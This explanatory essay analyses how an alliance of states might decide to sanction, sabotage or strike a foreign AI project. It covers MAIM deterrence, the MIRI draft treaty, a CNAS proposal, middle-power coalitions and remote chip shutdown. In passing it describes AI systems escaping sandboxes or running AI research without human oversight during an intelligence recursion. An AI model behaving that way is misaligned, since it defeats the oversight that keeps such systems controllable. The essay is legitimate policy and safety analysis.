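# Who must consent before an alliance sabotages, sanctions or strikes an outside AI project

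## Joint AI projects and the idea of stopping a rival by force

A joint AI project is an effort by several states to develop advanced artificial intelligence together or to keep it under common control. The members might share a laboratory and chips, or they might only agree on limits and inspect one another, in which case "alliance" is the more natural word. They would build or restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and beyond it superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No joint AGI project exists today, but researchers have drafted agreements for one. Under some of these drafts, members would stop outsiders who come close to building a dangerous system.

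In an invented case, nine states run a joint AI project. Their intelligence services report, with moderate confidence, that a company in a tenth state is months away from superintelligence. One member has aircraft that can reach the company's main data centre and wants to destroy it within weeks. Another has read the same intelligence and thinks the company is exaggerating to please its investors. A third borders the tenth state and expects to take the first retaliation, whoever flies the mission. The other six would rather begin with sanctions or wait for a better report.

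If one member of a nine-state alliance may strike a company in a tenth state without the others' consent, it can start a war for all nine over a false alarm, because it may have misread what the company was building. If all nine must agree, one hesitant cabinet can delay action against a real threat until the system exists. The eight members that don't carry out the strike are still involved, since the attacker relies on intelligence they helped gather, and the tenth state has no particular reason to believe they knew nothing.

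### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the writing about states attacking one another's AI projects starts from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation should deter it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

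The argument for stopping a rival by force begins with the premise that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe a state that keeps control and whose AI scientists and engineers develop new weapons faster than anyone else can counter them, perhaps even undermining nuclear deterrence. They add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the builder loses control, the system threatens every state, including the builder.

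Both fears are greatest during what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next with little human oversight. A recursion could put one state far ahead of the others, and it is also a likely point at which to lose control. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore propose it as a red line, an activity to which states declare their response in advance. They say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while a critic, David Abecassis, argues that it could be days to weeks. The difference matters to the nine members because their cabinets can meet, argue and request more evidence within six months, but in ten days they can do little more than carry out a decision they have already made.

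Governments have begun to voice both fears. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, noted in September that China's state security minister had just written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator was warning about frontier models escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. This suggests that the fork describes how officials think, though writing an article is far from being ready to attack anything.

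The two fears would probably divide an alliance differently. When the worry is loss of control, the members' interests align, since a runaway system is as bad for a cautious member as for a bold one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even the builder's allies would be gravely concerned. When the worry is that the tenth state will succeed and dominate, the members' interests can diverge. A member that trades heavily with the tenth state, or has its protection, may find tolerable an outcome that its neighbour regards as conquest. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also ask whether AGI could tempt states into war both to secure its advantages and to deny them to rivals. The members of a joint project to build AGI have both motives. A member that calls for a strike may be afraid of the outsider's system or of coming second,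 and its partners will have trouble telling which.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways a state could act against a rival's AI project as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, by which the state learns what the rival is building and where, without damaging anything. The second is covert sabotage, in which the state interferes with the project and hides its involvement, so the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary failure. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts the work openly and gives up secrecy. If digital means fail, the next rung is a kinetic strike, a physical attack on a data centre or the power plant that feeds it. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI. Sanctions are not on the ladder, although Hendrycks and Khoja point out that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months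 or years.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, to stop a rival's AI system from coming into existence. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks and presents MAIM as something states will do anyway and should do in an orderly way. Critics dispute that it would be orderly or that it would deter anyone.

Whether a state would escalate depends heavily on which state it is acting against. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are doubtful about preventive war between the two leaders in AI, China and the United States. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's project. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like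 harmless activity. But they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might run a similar risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. So in the nine-member case, the identity of the tenth state matters as much as the quality of the intelligence on its project. If the tenth state has nuclear weapons, a member that asks for a strike is asking the other eight to share the risk of nuclear war.

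### What the theory leaves open for an alliance

Hendrycks and colleagues treat each state as a single actor and expect rivals to disable a project if any one of them finds its risk unacceptable. Among states that do not consult one another, no government needs another's permission, so the most easily alarmed one with the means to act decides for everyone. Within an alliance, letting one member decide for all is a rule that somebody has to choose. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers little guidance on that choice. It mentions joint off-switches, which are shared means of halting a project, but it contains no procedure by which several states would decide to use one, and it barely discusses an international consortium among the strategies it compares.

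Related work has the same gap. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter presentation of MAIM, calls on the United States to make the threat and says that rivals must expect a response to any destabilizing project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND, models two main players, the United States and China. In the model's simplest version they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both the highest growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, had earlier considered a situation closer to the nine-member case, in which a country outside an international agreement builds a large computing cluster. A comment on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quotes his advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", which does not specify who gives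 the order, and likens it to the MAIM ladder.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closest to asking who must consent. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and their research agenda includes a scenario in which countries hold AI progress down by threatening to sabotage one another. The questions they list but do not answer include how countries could coordinate to set up a capacity for sabotage, what the escalation ladder is, which provocations permit which responses, and whether states should write their red lines into an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja add that minimal forms of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. If a group does the enforcing, it needs a way to decide when to act.

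### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

In arguments about AI, people often use "preemptive action" for anything meant to stop an outside project before it produces a dangerous system. The phrase covers both an export ban and an air raid. It would be odd if both needed the same consent, because they differ in how visible they are, how easily a state can reverse them, and how fast they work.

Sanctions are public almost by definition. The members can lift an embargo in a day, though the target does not get its lost months back. The weakness of sanctions is that they work slowly. A company that already has its chips can keep training through a chip embargo, so if the outsider in the nine-member case really is months away, sanctions may come too late to do anything except send a signal. Whatever the treaty says, sanctions also need the consent of any member that makes the goods, because the target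 can still get them if that member will not withhold them.

Covert sabotage works only while few people know about it, and asking nine cabinets for consent, along with their advisers and lawyers, would probably expose it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter even when nobody can tell who did the damage. That suits a state acting alone, but in an alliance one member could sabotage the outside project without its partners knowing who was responsible. If the truth came out later, they would share the blame for something they had never discussed. The victim can usually repair the damage or start the work again, so sabotage mostly delays a project. An overt cyberattack gives up the secrecy and shows the target that someone is prepared to go further. Either can be slow, because a state must prepare well in advance, and Barnett and Scher worry that governments are slow and may not have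 the means ready when they want them.

A kinetic strike is fast once a government with forces in range gives the order, but it is public and irreversible, and it affects people who have nothing to do with the project. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) says that some banking operators in the United Arab Emirates reported outages after attacks on Amazon's data centres there in March 2026, and that an accidental fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages. A dedicated AI facility might serve fewer outside customers than a commercial cloud site, and the Center for AI Safety wants states to build data centres away from cities so that an attack on one is less likely to widen into a war. Even so, the alliance member that strikes cannot be sure who else depends on the facility.

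Wide consent is slow, and governments turn to the measures that are hardest to reverse when they think they have run out of time. This is a problem for any rule that requires more members to consent as measures get harder to reverse, from a few for an embargo to all nine for a strike. Sabotage does not fit such a rule at all, because secrecy is a reason to ask few members even though shared blame is a reason to ask many.

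### An attack about to happen, and a danger further off

Lawyers use "preemptive" more narrowly than people who write about AI, and the difference affects who must consent. Self-defence in the plainest sense answers an armed attack that has already begun. The Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, separates this from two kinds of earlier action. In anticipatory self-defence, a state uses force because it believes an attack is impending, and it must then show that the attack was real and imminent. An example is shooting at an army massed on the border with its engines running. Preventive force is aimed at a threat that lies, in the foundation's phrase, "just over the horizon", as when a state bombs a factory that might equip such an army in three years.

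International opinion treats strikes against imminent threats quite differently from strikes against non-imminent ones. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, an article on a 2004 UN panel report, says that the UN accepts a preemptive strike if an attack is imminent. For threats that are "urgent but non-imminent", the panel urged the Security Council to consider backing early action, which leaves the decision with the Council rather than the state that feels threatened.

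The strike in the nine-member case looks preventive on any ordinary reading, because the company training the AI system has attacked nobody and nobody has evidence that the tenth state is about to attack. Some advocates of early action reply that imminence means something else here. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect powerful states to regard a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. On this view, a threat is imminent when the last chance to stop the system is close, whether or not an attack is. The difference matters for consent because a member facing a danger that is imminent in the old sense may have no time to ask anyone, which gives it some excuse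 for acting first and explaining afterwards. That excuse is much weaker if the danger is months away and there is time to ask.

### Decision rules

A decision rule sets how many members, and which ones, must agree before the group acts. Under the least demanding rule, any one member's agreement is enough. A set minority is a fixed number smaller than half, such as three of the nine. A majority is more than half, a qualified majority is a larger share, often two thirds or three quarters, and unanimity is everyone. If *k* of *n* members must agree, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block the action.

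| Decision rule | Members who must agree, of nine | Refusals that block action |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 1 | 9 |
| Set minority (three) | 3 | 7 |
| Majority | 5 | 5 |
| Qualified majority (two thirds) | 6 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

Besides setting how many members must agree, a treaty can require that particular members be among them, such as those with nuclear weapons or those within range of retaliation. It can also give some members a veto, which lets any one of them block an action the others want. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lets a technical body make quick decisions about limits on AI, which stand unless a member of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, vetoes them. A veto resembles a unanimity rule, except that the action goes ahead while a government is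 undecided instead of waiting for its consent. An alliance could also use different rules for different actions, such as a majority vote for sanctions and the consent of all nine members for a strike.

Five positions on whose consent preemptive action needs follow from these choices:

- Any member may act alone once it judges the danger grave enough.
- The members fix their responses in advance, so that a listed event, or the vote of a set minority, is enough to trigger them.
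- The members must agree first, by a majority, a qualified majority or unanimity, when the case arises.
- Only the UN Security Council may authorize force, whatever the members have agreed among themselves.
- Nobody should authorize preemptive action against an outside project at all.

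## The view that any member may act alone

Under the most permissive of the five positions, any member of an alliance may sanction, sabotage or bomb an outside project once that member judges the danger grave enough. Researchers at MIRI wrote a version of this position into the draft agreement they published in November 2025, and the arguments for it are stronger than they first appear.

### The case for letting one member decide

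A state is not normally justified in attacking a company abroad because it dislikes what the company makes. Superintelligence would be an exception if the people who fear it most are right, because a system that escapes its builder's control would endanger every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares, in its notes, a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On this view, a member that stops a non-member from building one is defending itself, and a state under attack does not need its allies' consent to respond.

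Requiring the partners' consent also lets one member decide for the rest. If all nine must agree before anyone acts, a single cabinet that refuses has decided for the other eight, just as a single cabinet that sends bombers has. It may refuse for reasons that have little to do with the danger, such as an upcoming election or the gas it buys from the tenth state. The tenth state can exploit a unanimity rule by bribing, frightening or persuading just one member, whereas if any member may act alone, it has to satisfy all nine. Because that threat is harder to escape, it might deter better, in which case nobody would have to carry it out.

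The MIRI drafters concede that no agreement can stop a member from taking steps it thinks its own security requires. A government that expects its population to die will not wait for a vote, and once it has broken the treaty to strike, it has little reason to respect the treaty's other rules about targets or civilians. The drafters would rather permit the strike and attach conditions to it. They note that similar agreements often leave such things unsaid, but say they spelled them out because clear incentives make the agreement more effective.

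This last argument is weaker than it seems. Some governments would act whatever the treaty said, but a rule can influence those that would hesitate if they expected eight partners to condemn them. A treaty that promises in advance that nobody will retaliate makes a strike less risky for these governments. That is welcome if they are right about the outside project, but it could lead to disaster if they are wrong. A government that chooses to strike alone is also more likely to be wrong than the average member, because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning parties can each act alone, the one that most overestimates the danger tends to act first.

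MIRI's companion essay *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals join to defeat an urgent common threat. Its examples include Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against the Axis, and the campaign against ISIS, in which the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq. The essay distinguishes such coalitions from NATO, whose purpose is to deter. Some governments and companies may be so sure they will win by building superintelligence that no threat can deter them, in which case the coalition has to make building it impossible. This is more aggressive than MAIM, which relies on deterrence.

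The analogy helps the case for acting alone, since allies who already share an enemy don't need to agree again before each attack. But the allies of 1942 had no doubt who the enemy was, while the nine members disagree about whether there is one. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat may not be clear, and expects it to become clearer with time. Yet the essay presents as plausible a future where either the United States or China is fairly convinced of the danger and the other has just enough doubt to pause. The convinced power would then probably strike first, and the doubtful one would learn what it had agreed to only after the strike.

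### What the MIRI draft permits

The MIRI draft would halt AI development well short of superintelligence, ideally in every country, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence, or imminently intends to, in violation of the agreement's limits. The target can be another party or an outsider that never accepted those limits.

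The drafters do not define "credible", but they define the aim broadly. Under Article II, anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without the coalition's authorization counts as aiming at superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). By the drafters' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many. So a member would only have to show that the company in the tenth state is training something on the scale of a good model from early 2025, not that it is close to superintelligence or even wants to build it. The drafters set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A low limit reduces the risk of missing a threat but makes false alarms more common, and under Article XII a false alarm can lead to an air raid.

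Outside "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a member must try milder steps before it acts. The drafters list trade restrictions and other economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but they set no minimum time for these to work. In the nine-member case months remain, so sanctions ought to come first. The member with the aircraft could reply that the estimate may be off by months, making the situation time-sensitive, and nobody has the authority to overrule that member beforehand.

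The member may then sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize its chips, disable its facilities or destroy its hardware by military force. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the danger as a pretext to take territory or topple a government. When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the member must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the targeted activities and assets, and commits the member to stop under stated conditions. The statement could give the tenth state less reason to prepare for an invasion, by showing that the attacker wants only one data centre. If the sabotage is covert, though, the member might never publish the statement, because it may wait until security permits.

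An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or when the acting member tells the coalition that the threat has passed. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, Article XI allows the Council to require more monitoring of the offender's AI work, make it relinquish AI hardware, call for sanctions against it or recommend protective actions. Apart from sanctions, these remedies are suited to a state running an illicit AI project and fit poorly when a state's offence was bombing such a project.

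The draft leaves most of the judgements along the way to the member that wants to act:

| Question | Who decides, in practice |
|---|---|
| Is the evidence credible? | The acting member |
| Is the case too urgent for milder steps? | The acting member |
| When is it safe to publish the statement? | The acting member |
| Has the threat passed? | The coalition or the acting member |
| Was the action justified? | The Executive Council, afterwards |
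| May inspectors visit a suspected site? | The Executive Council, beforehand and by consensus |

### Inspecting needs consent and striking does not

The MIRI draft sets a stricter procedure for inspecting a suspected data centre than for destroying one. A member needs nobody's advance approval for a protective action, but Article X requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Initially, this means both Washington and Beijing must approve. The host country then has 24 hours to open the site, and both the host and the member that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors. No party has to admit more than twenty inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

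The inspection rule is understandable, because neither China nor the United States would be likely to sign an agreement that let any member send inspectors through its data centres at will. But combined with Article XII, the rule perversely gives a member reason to strike without first asking for an inspection. If it asks, it may get a refusal, which puts its partners' doubts on record. The request may also alert the suspect, and inspectors who find nothing would ruin the argument for a strike.

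The later review, however, gives a government reason to request an inspection before it acts. The drafters call protective actions a last resort, and a government that never asked to look inside the building would have trouble showing that it had no other option. This pressure is probably real for a small member, but it is much weaker for the United States and China, which sit on the reviewing body. Those two also need inspectors less, because they have large intelligence services and the coalition's technical body must pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. The draft creates no such duty towards the other parties, which could therefore strike without having seen all the evidence.

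The draft could easily be changed to let any member trigger an inspection, and to extend the promise not to retaliate only to members that had asked for an inspection when time allowed. This would not solve the problem of outside projects, because a non-party has no duty to admit inspectors within 24 hours or at all, although the Council may ask it for information. The tenth state might still invite inspectors if it believed a clean result would protect the company. The draft gives it little reason to believe this, because a protective action must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, but nothing in Article XII rules out an action after a clean inspection.

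The MIRI drafters hope that a fast timetable will persuade members to let the Council rule before they act. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another party notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, their model, allows ten days, and they suggest that even five may prove too long. David Abecassis, one of the four drafters, estimates that superintelligence would follow recursion within days to weeks. If he is right, five days might be most of the time available.

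The timetable has two gaps, however. It sets deadlines for the accused party but none for the Council, which can take as long as it likes to rule. The deadlines also apply only to disputes between parties, so if the suspect is a company in a state that never joined, a worried member has no date by which it can expect an answer. The drafters' hope is therefore better founded when one party suspects another than when the suspect is an outside project.

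### Retaliation and review

The parties have promised not to retaliate, but the tenth state, the government most likely to do so, has made no such promise. It can hit back at the attacker or at whichever member is easiest to reach. The member on its border expects to be hit first but had no say in the decision. Every party gave general consent when it signed, but to actions it could not foresee, by governments whose evidence it may never see. A party that changes its mind cannot leave quickly, because Article XV requires twelve months' notice. During that time the departing state must remove its large chip clusters or make them inoperable, and after leaving it can still face protective actions if it starts building superintelligence.

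The promise is also unreliable between parties. Article XII covers parties as well as outsiders, so the United States could in principle destroy a Chinese data centre, and China would have promised in advance not to regard this as a provocation. It is hard to imagine any Chinese government keeping that promise. It covers only "measured" actions that meet the article's requirements, so China could disregard it without openly breaking the agreement, by saying that this action did not meet them.

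The Executive Council would judge whether a member had misused its power to act alone, and here the design may fail altogether. The MIRI draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, and no clause makes a member stand aside when the Council reviews that member's own conduct. If a finding of misuse counts as a proactive decision, which the draft leaves unsettled, the United States and China could each block a finding that its own strike was disproportionate. Either could also protect a friendly state. Only small states without a friend on the Council would have much to fear from a review, and they are the least able to mount a strike. The drafters expect that the Council may admit other powerful states, but under a consensus rule each new member could also block a finding.

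The same difficulty affects the end of an action. If the technical body is responsible for certifying that the dangerous work has stopped, either Council member can veto its certificate, so an attacker on the Council could keep its own campaign within the rules for longer than anyone else thought necessary. The version of Article XII published by If Anyone Builds It provides slightly more accountability because the Council must also report each review to a Conference of the Parties. A government that blocked a finding against itself would have to do so in front of the whole membership, although the article gives the conference no power to overturn the result.

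The agreement deals with urgency more cautiously elsewhere. The head of the technical body can change the training limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. An alliance could use the same rule for measures that it can undo. For example, one member could begin an embargo alone, and the embargo would lapse after a month without the partners' approval. The rule would not work for a kinetic strike, because letting the authority lapse would not restore a destroyed data centre.

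### The argument for planning American strikes on China

The MIRI drafters wrote for a coalition that does not exist. Jacob Stokes asks what a real government might do on its own in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, helps lead CNAS's work on Indo-Pacific security. His report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how the United States and China would behave. He recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

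Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's argument that a "laggard state", a country that has fallen behind, could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and adds that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. According to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need to strike the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. He compares this with how Cold War policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons, starting from the science and working towards policy. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his judgement that a strike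 would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

The reaction was mostly scorn or alarm. The headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) mocked the idea that blowing up rivals is a form of competition, and *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German site WinFuture, called the proposal crazy. Both headlines present a recommendation to plan for a strike as a recommendation to carry one out. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. In China, 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) carried the charge that Stokes had used a technology nobody has built to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. A 看看新闻 report featuring a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute described such talk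 in its headline as a sign that the Americans are rattled.

The Chinese coverage suggests that one member's planning could affect an alliance long before any strike. Although Stokes is a private analyst, Chinese media read his report as exposing American intentions. If a government held the exercise he proposes, its allies would be suspected of knowing about it, and those that host American bases would have particular reason to worry. Stokes does want diplomatic channels on AI with allies as well as with China. But the exercise is about when the United States might intervene, and his description of it doesn't mention who else would have to agree.

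The appeal to common danger is also weaker in Stokes's case than in MIRI's. A party to the MIRI agreement that bombed a data centre would itself have given up the race to superintelligence, so it could plausibly say that it was protecting everyone. In Stokes's scenario, the United States would strike to stop China from getting AGI first while continuing to develop its own. Allies that fear a loss of control might see no benefit in such a strike, and China would certainly see it as an attempt to win the race.

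Several findings in CNAS's report also count against leaving the decision to one government. Stokes doubts that AGI is the guiding aim of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley. If he is right, a false alarm about Chinese intentions is more likely. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this might not work, so waiting may be less dangerous than an alarmed government assumes. He also warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event that anyone can observe. A government that meant to strike just before China reached AGI could then never be sure when its last chance was, and would be tempted to strike early.

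## The view that responses should be fixed in advance or triggered by a minority

The members of an alliance can also agree, when they sign the treaty, what they will do if an outside project reaches a certain point. Nobody then has to win over nine cabinets during a crisis. In the nine-member case, each parliament would have debated the embargo at ratification, perhaps years before anyone had heard of the company in the tenth state. A hesitant government could refuse only by staying out of the treaty.

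A 2025 plan for a coalition of middle powers relies on a list of events, each with its own response. A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" AI deterrence keeps a vote but mostly sets a low threshold, so a few members can act and the rest cannot stop them.

### A treaty for middle powers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, wrote the 2025 plan for countries that can neither compete with the United States and China in a race to superintelligence nor make them stop. Such a country may end up making what the organisations call the "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its sovereignty will be respected after the superpower wins. Even a superpower that intended to respect it might lose control of its AI, and the ally could do nothing about that. The organisations therefore propose that middle powers band together to prevent anyone from building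 superintelligence. The outside project could then be American, and the tenth state could be the one that several members rely on for their defence.

From the start, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to everyone outside the agreement and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. The agreement would also set red lines for outsiders' AI research beyond the reach of inspectors, with a stated penalty for crossing each one. As the research becomes more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation.

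All the members take each step together. This tells outsiders in advance how the alliance will respond when each line is crossed, and it spreads the retaliation. If the tenth state wants to punish an embargo with tariffs, it has to impose them on nine countries, at some cost to itself, instead of singling one out. Acting together gives less protection against missiles, because the member on the tenth state's border is still the easiest to reach, however many others have joined the embargo.

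In extreme cases, members could go beyond economic measures. The coalition would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence, though many international lawyers would dispute that claim. All members must impose the economic penalties at once, but a member may choose whether to claim self-defence. The list is therefore most definite about embargoes, which members can lift, and least specific about who must agree to an air raid, which a member could launch alone on a literal reading.

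The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Until then, no country would have to antagonize a superpower from a position of weakness. The authors think a coalition of that size could form without a superpower's help and could put real pressure on one. Rich countries would find the population condition harder to meet. The European Union and Japan together have about a fifth of world GDP at market exchange rates but only about 7% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous states.

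After that, the authors hope each new member will make staying outside more damaging, until a superpower sees that it could undermine its rival by joining. They concede that this depends on timing, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept huge temporary losses for a chance at total victory. A critic put the dangerous period at two to five years before superintelligence. One of the authors found that reasonable and said it was why the plan includes self-defence. The same author would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any of its penalties, so governments that sign should expect to have to keep their promise.

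### Who says that a red line has been crossed

A list of red lines settles how the members will respond, but they can still disagree about what has happened. Inside the coalition, the proposal would rely on a verification system such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft agreement. The company in the tenth state is outside that system, so the members would have to judge its work from satellite pictures, electricity use, chip purchases and informants' reports. They might be able to count chips this way, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether AI systems have taken over a company's research, particularly if they do so gradually.

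If each government judges the facts for itself, the allies stop escalating together as soon as two of them disagree. If they vote, a government that fears retaliation can say that the evidence is thin, and if the voting threshold is high, it regains its veto. A technical panel would be quicker and harder to intimidate, but nine governments would then have promised to cut off trade with a major power on the judgment of a few experts. Many governments would accept that for export controls on chips, but hardly any would for full economic isolation.

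The list also goes out of date. The multi-sovereign proposal estimates that better training methods make computation about three times as productive each year. If the members draw a red line at a given amount of computation, after three years a company could build the same system with one twenty-seventh of that amount and never cross the line. Somebody has to keep lowering the line. If each change needs every member's agreement, one member can again block a response, this time in advance, by refusing to lower the line. If a technical body can change the line alone, the members have consented to penalties for conduct they did not have in mind when they signed.

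Members may also refuse to carry out what they promised. An embargo needs each country's customs officers and banks to enforce it, and a government can obstruct it for months without announcing that it has broken the treaty. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan honest about what it would take to constrain the superpowers, but an "outright impossible sell". He reads it as an all-in strategy with no off-ramps, in which any member that defects stands to gain a great deal. Even a government that takes the danger seriously has good reason to hesitate over the first sanction if it sees no way to step back from full isolation.

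### Picking off members one at a time

The United States could target coalition members individually rather than retaliate against the whole coalition, offering one a trade deal and threatening another's security guarantee. Each member that gave way would leave the rest more exposed. When the critic raised this, the author who replied called it a good point and said the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought the coalition would ultimately need leaders who truly believed in the danger. A government would be hard to tempt if it thought that even the best outcome of superintelligence was American dominance that effectively ended its country.

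Recent experience supports the critic. Alexander Hynd observed on the University of Melbourne podcast Ear to Asia (2026) that middle powers in Asia have answered economic coercion by competing for the best separate deal. Asialink's *Middle power prisoners* draws a similar lesson from how Australia and Canada responded to President Trump's tariffs.

Washington is already making countries choose sides on AI. According to *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, the State Department drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they would lose their place in the American AI coalition if they joined China's. The European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led framework for AI supply chains, in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees this as a sign of Europe's fragmentation, but adds that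 middle powers default to Washington's framework when they have not built their own. That tendency lends the plan some support.

These governments were bargaining over tariffs and market access, where a separate deal can leave a country better off. The author answers that no separate deal protects anyone from a superintelligence that escapes control. This is a good answer if nearly every member's leaders believe it and keep believing it through changes of government. But leaders that sure of the danger might well impose sanctions without a treaty. The advance commitment has to keep half-convinced members from defecting, and a superpower would approach those members first. Penalties for defection help only while enough members remain to impose them, so they might deter the first member from leaving but would do little once several have left.

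### Multi-sovereign deterrence

The 2026 proposal extends MAIM from rival states to the members of a common institution. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few monitored sites and develop AI there under supervision. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a shared executive in 1952. The organisation and its member states would each have a way to stop dangerous work, so neither would have to rely on the other.

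The organisation would answer violations by withholding what it controls, and the share of members that must agree would rise with the severity of the penalty. The states' own measures do not follow this pattern:

| Measure | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Restrict access to the most advanced AI models | A small share of members |
| Cut off access to all advanced models | A larger share |
| Reduce access to computing power in general | A broad consensus |
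| Switch off chips remotely | About 30% of members |
| Strike a facility | Any state able to do it |

The 30% threshold is an illustration, and the author would consider a higher figure, possibly above half. In the nine-member alliance, 30% means three members. The author wants the bar low so that no bloc can shield a dangerous project by colluding with it or declining to act. With a trigger of three, seven of the nine members would have to stay passive to protect the project, instead of five under majority rule. A low bar also gives small states a power they would otherwise lack. Requiring three members still gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because a government that misreads the intelligence must persuade two others before it can halt anything. A lower bar does mean more false alarms, but a project wrongly switched off loses working time and its building is not destroyed.

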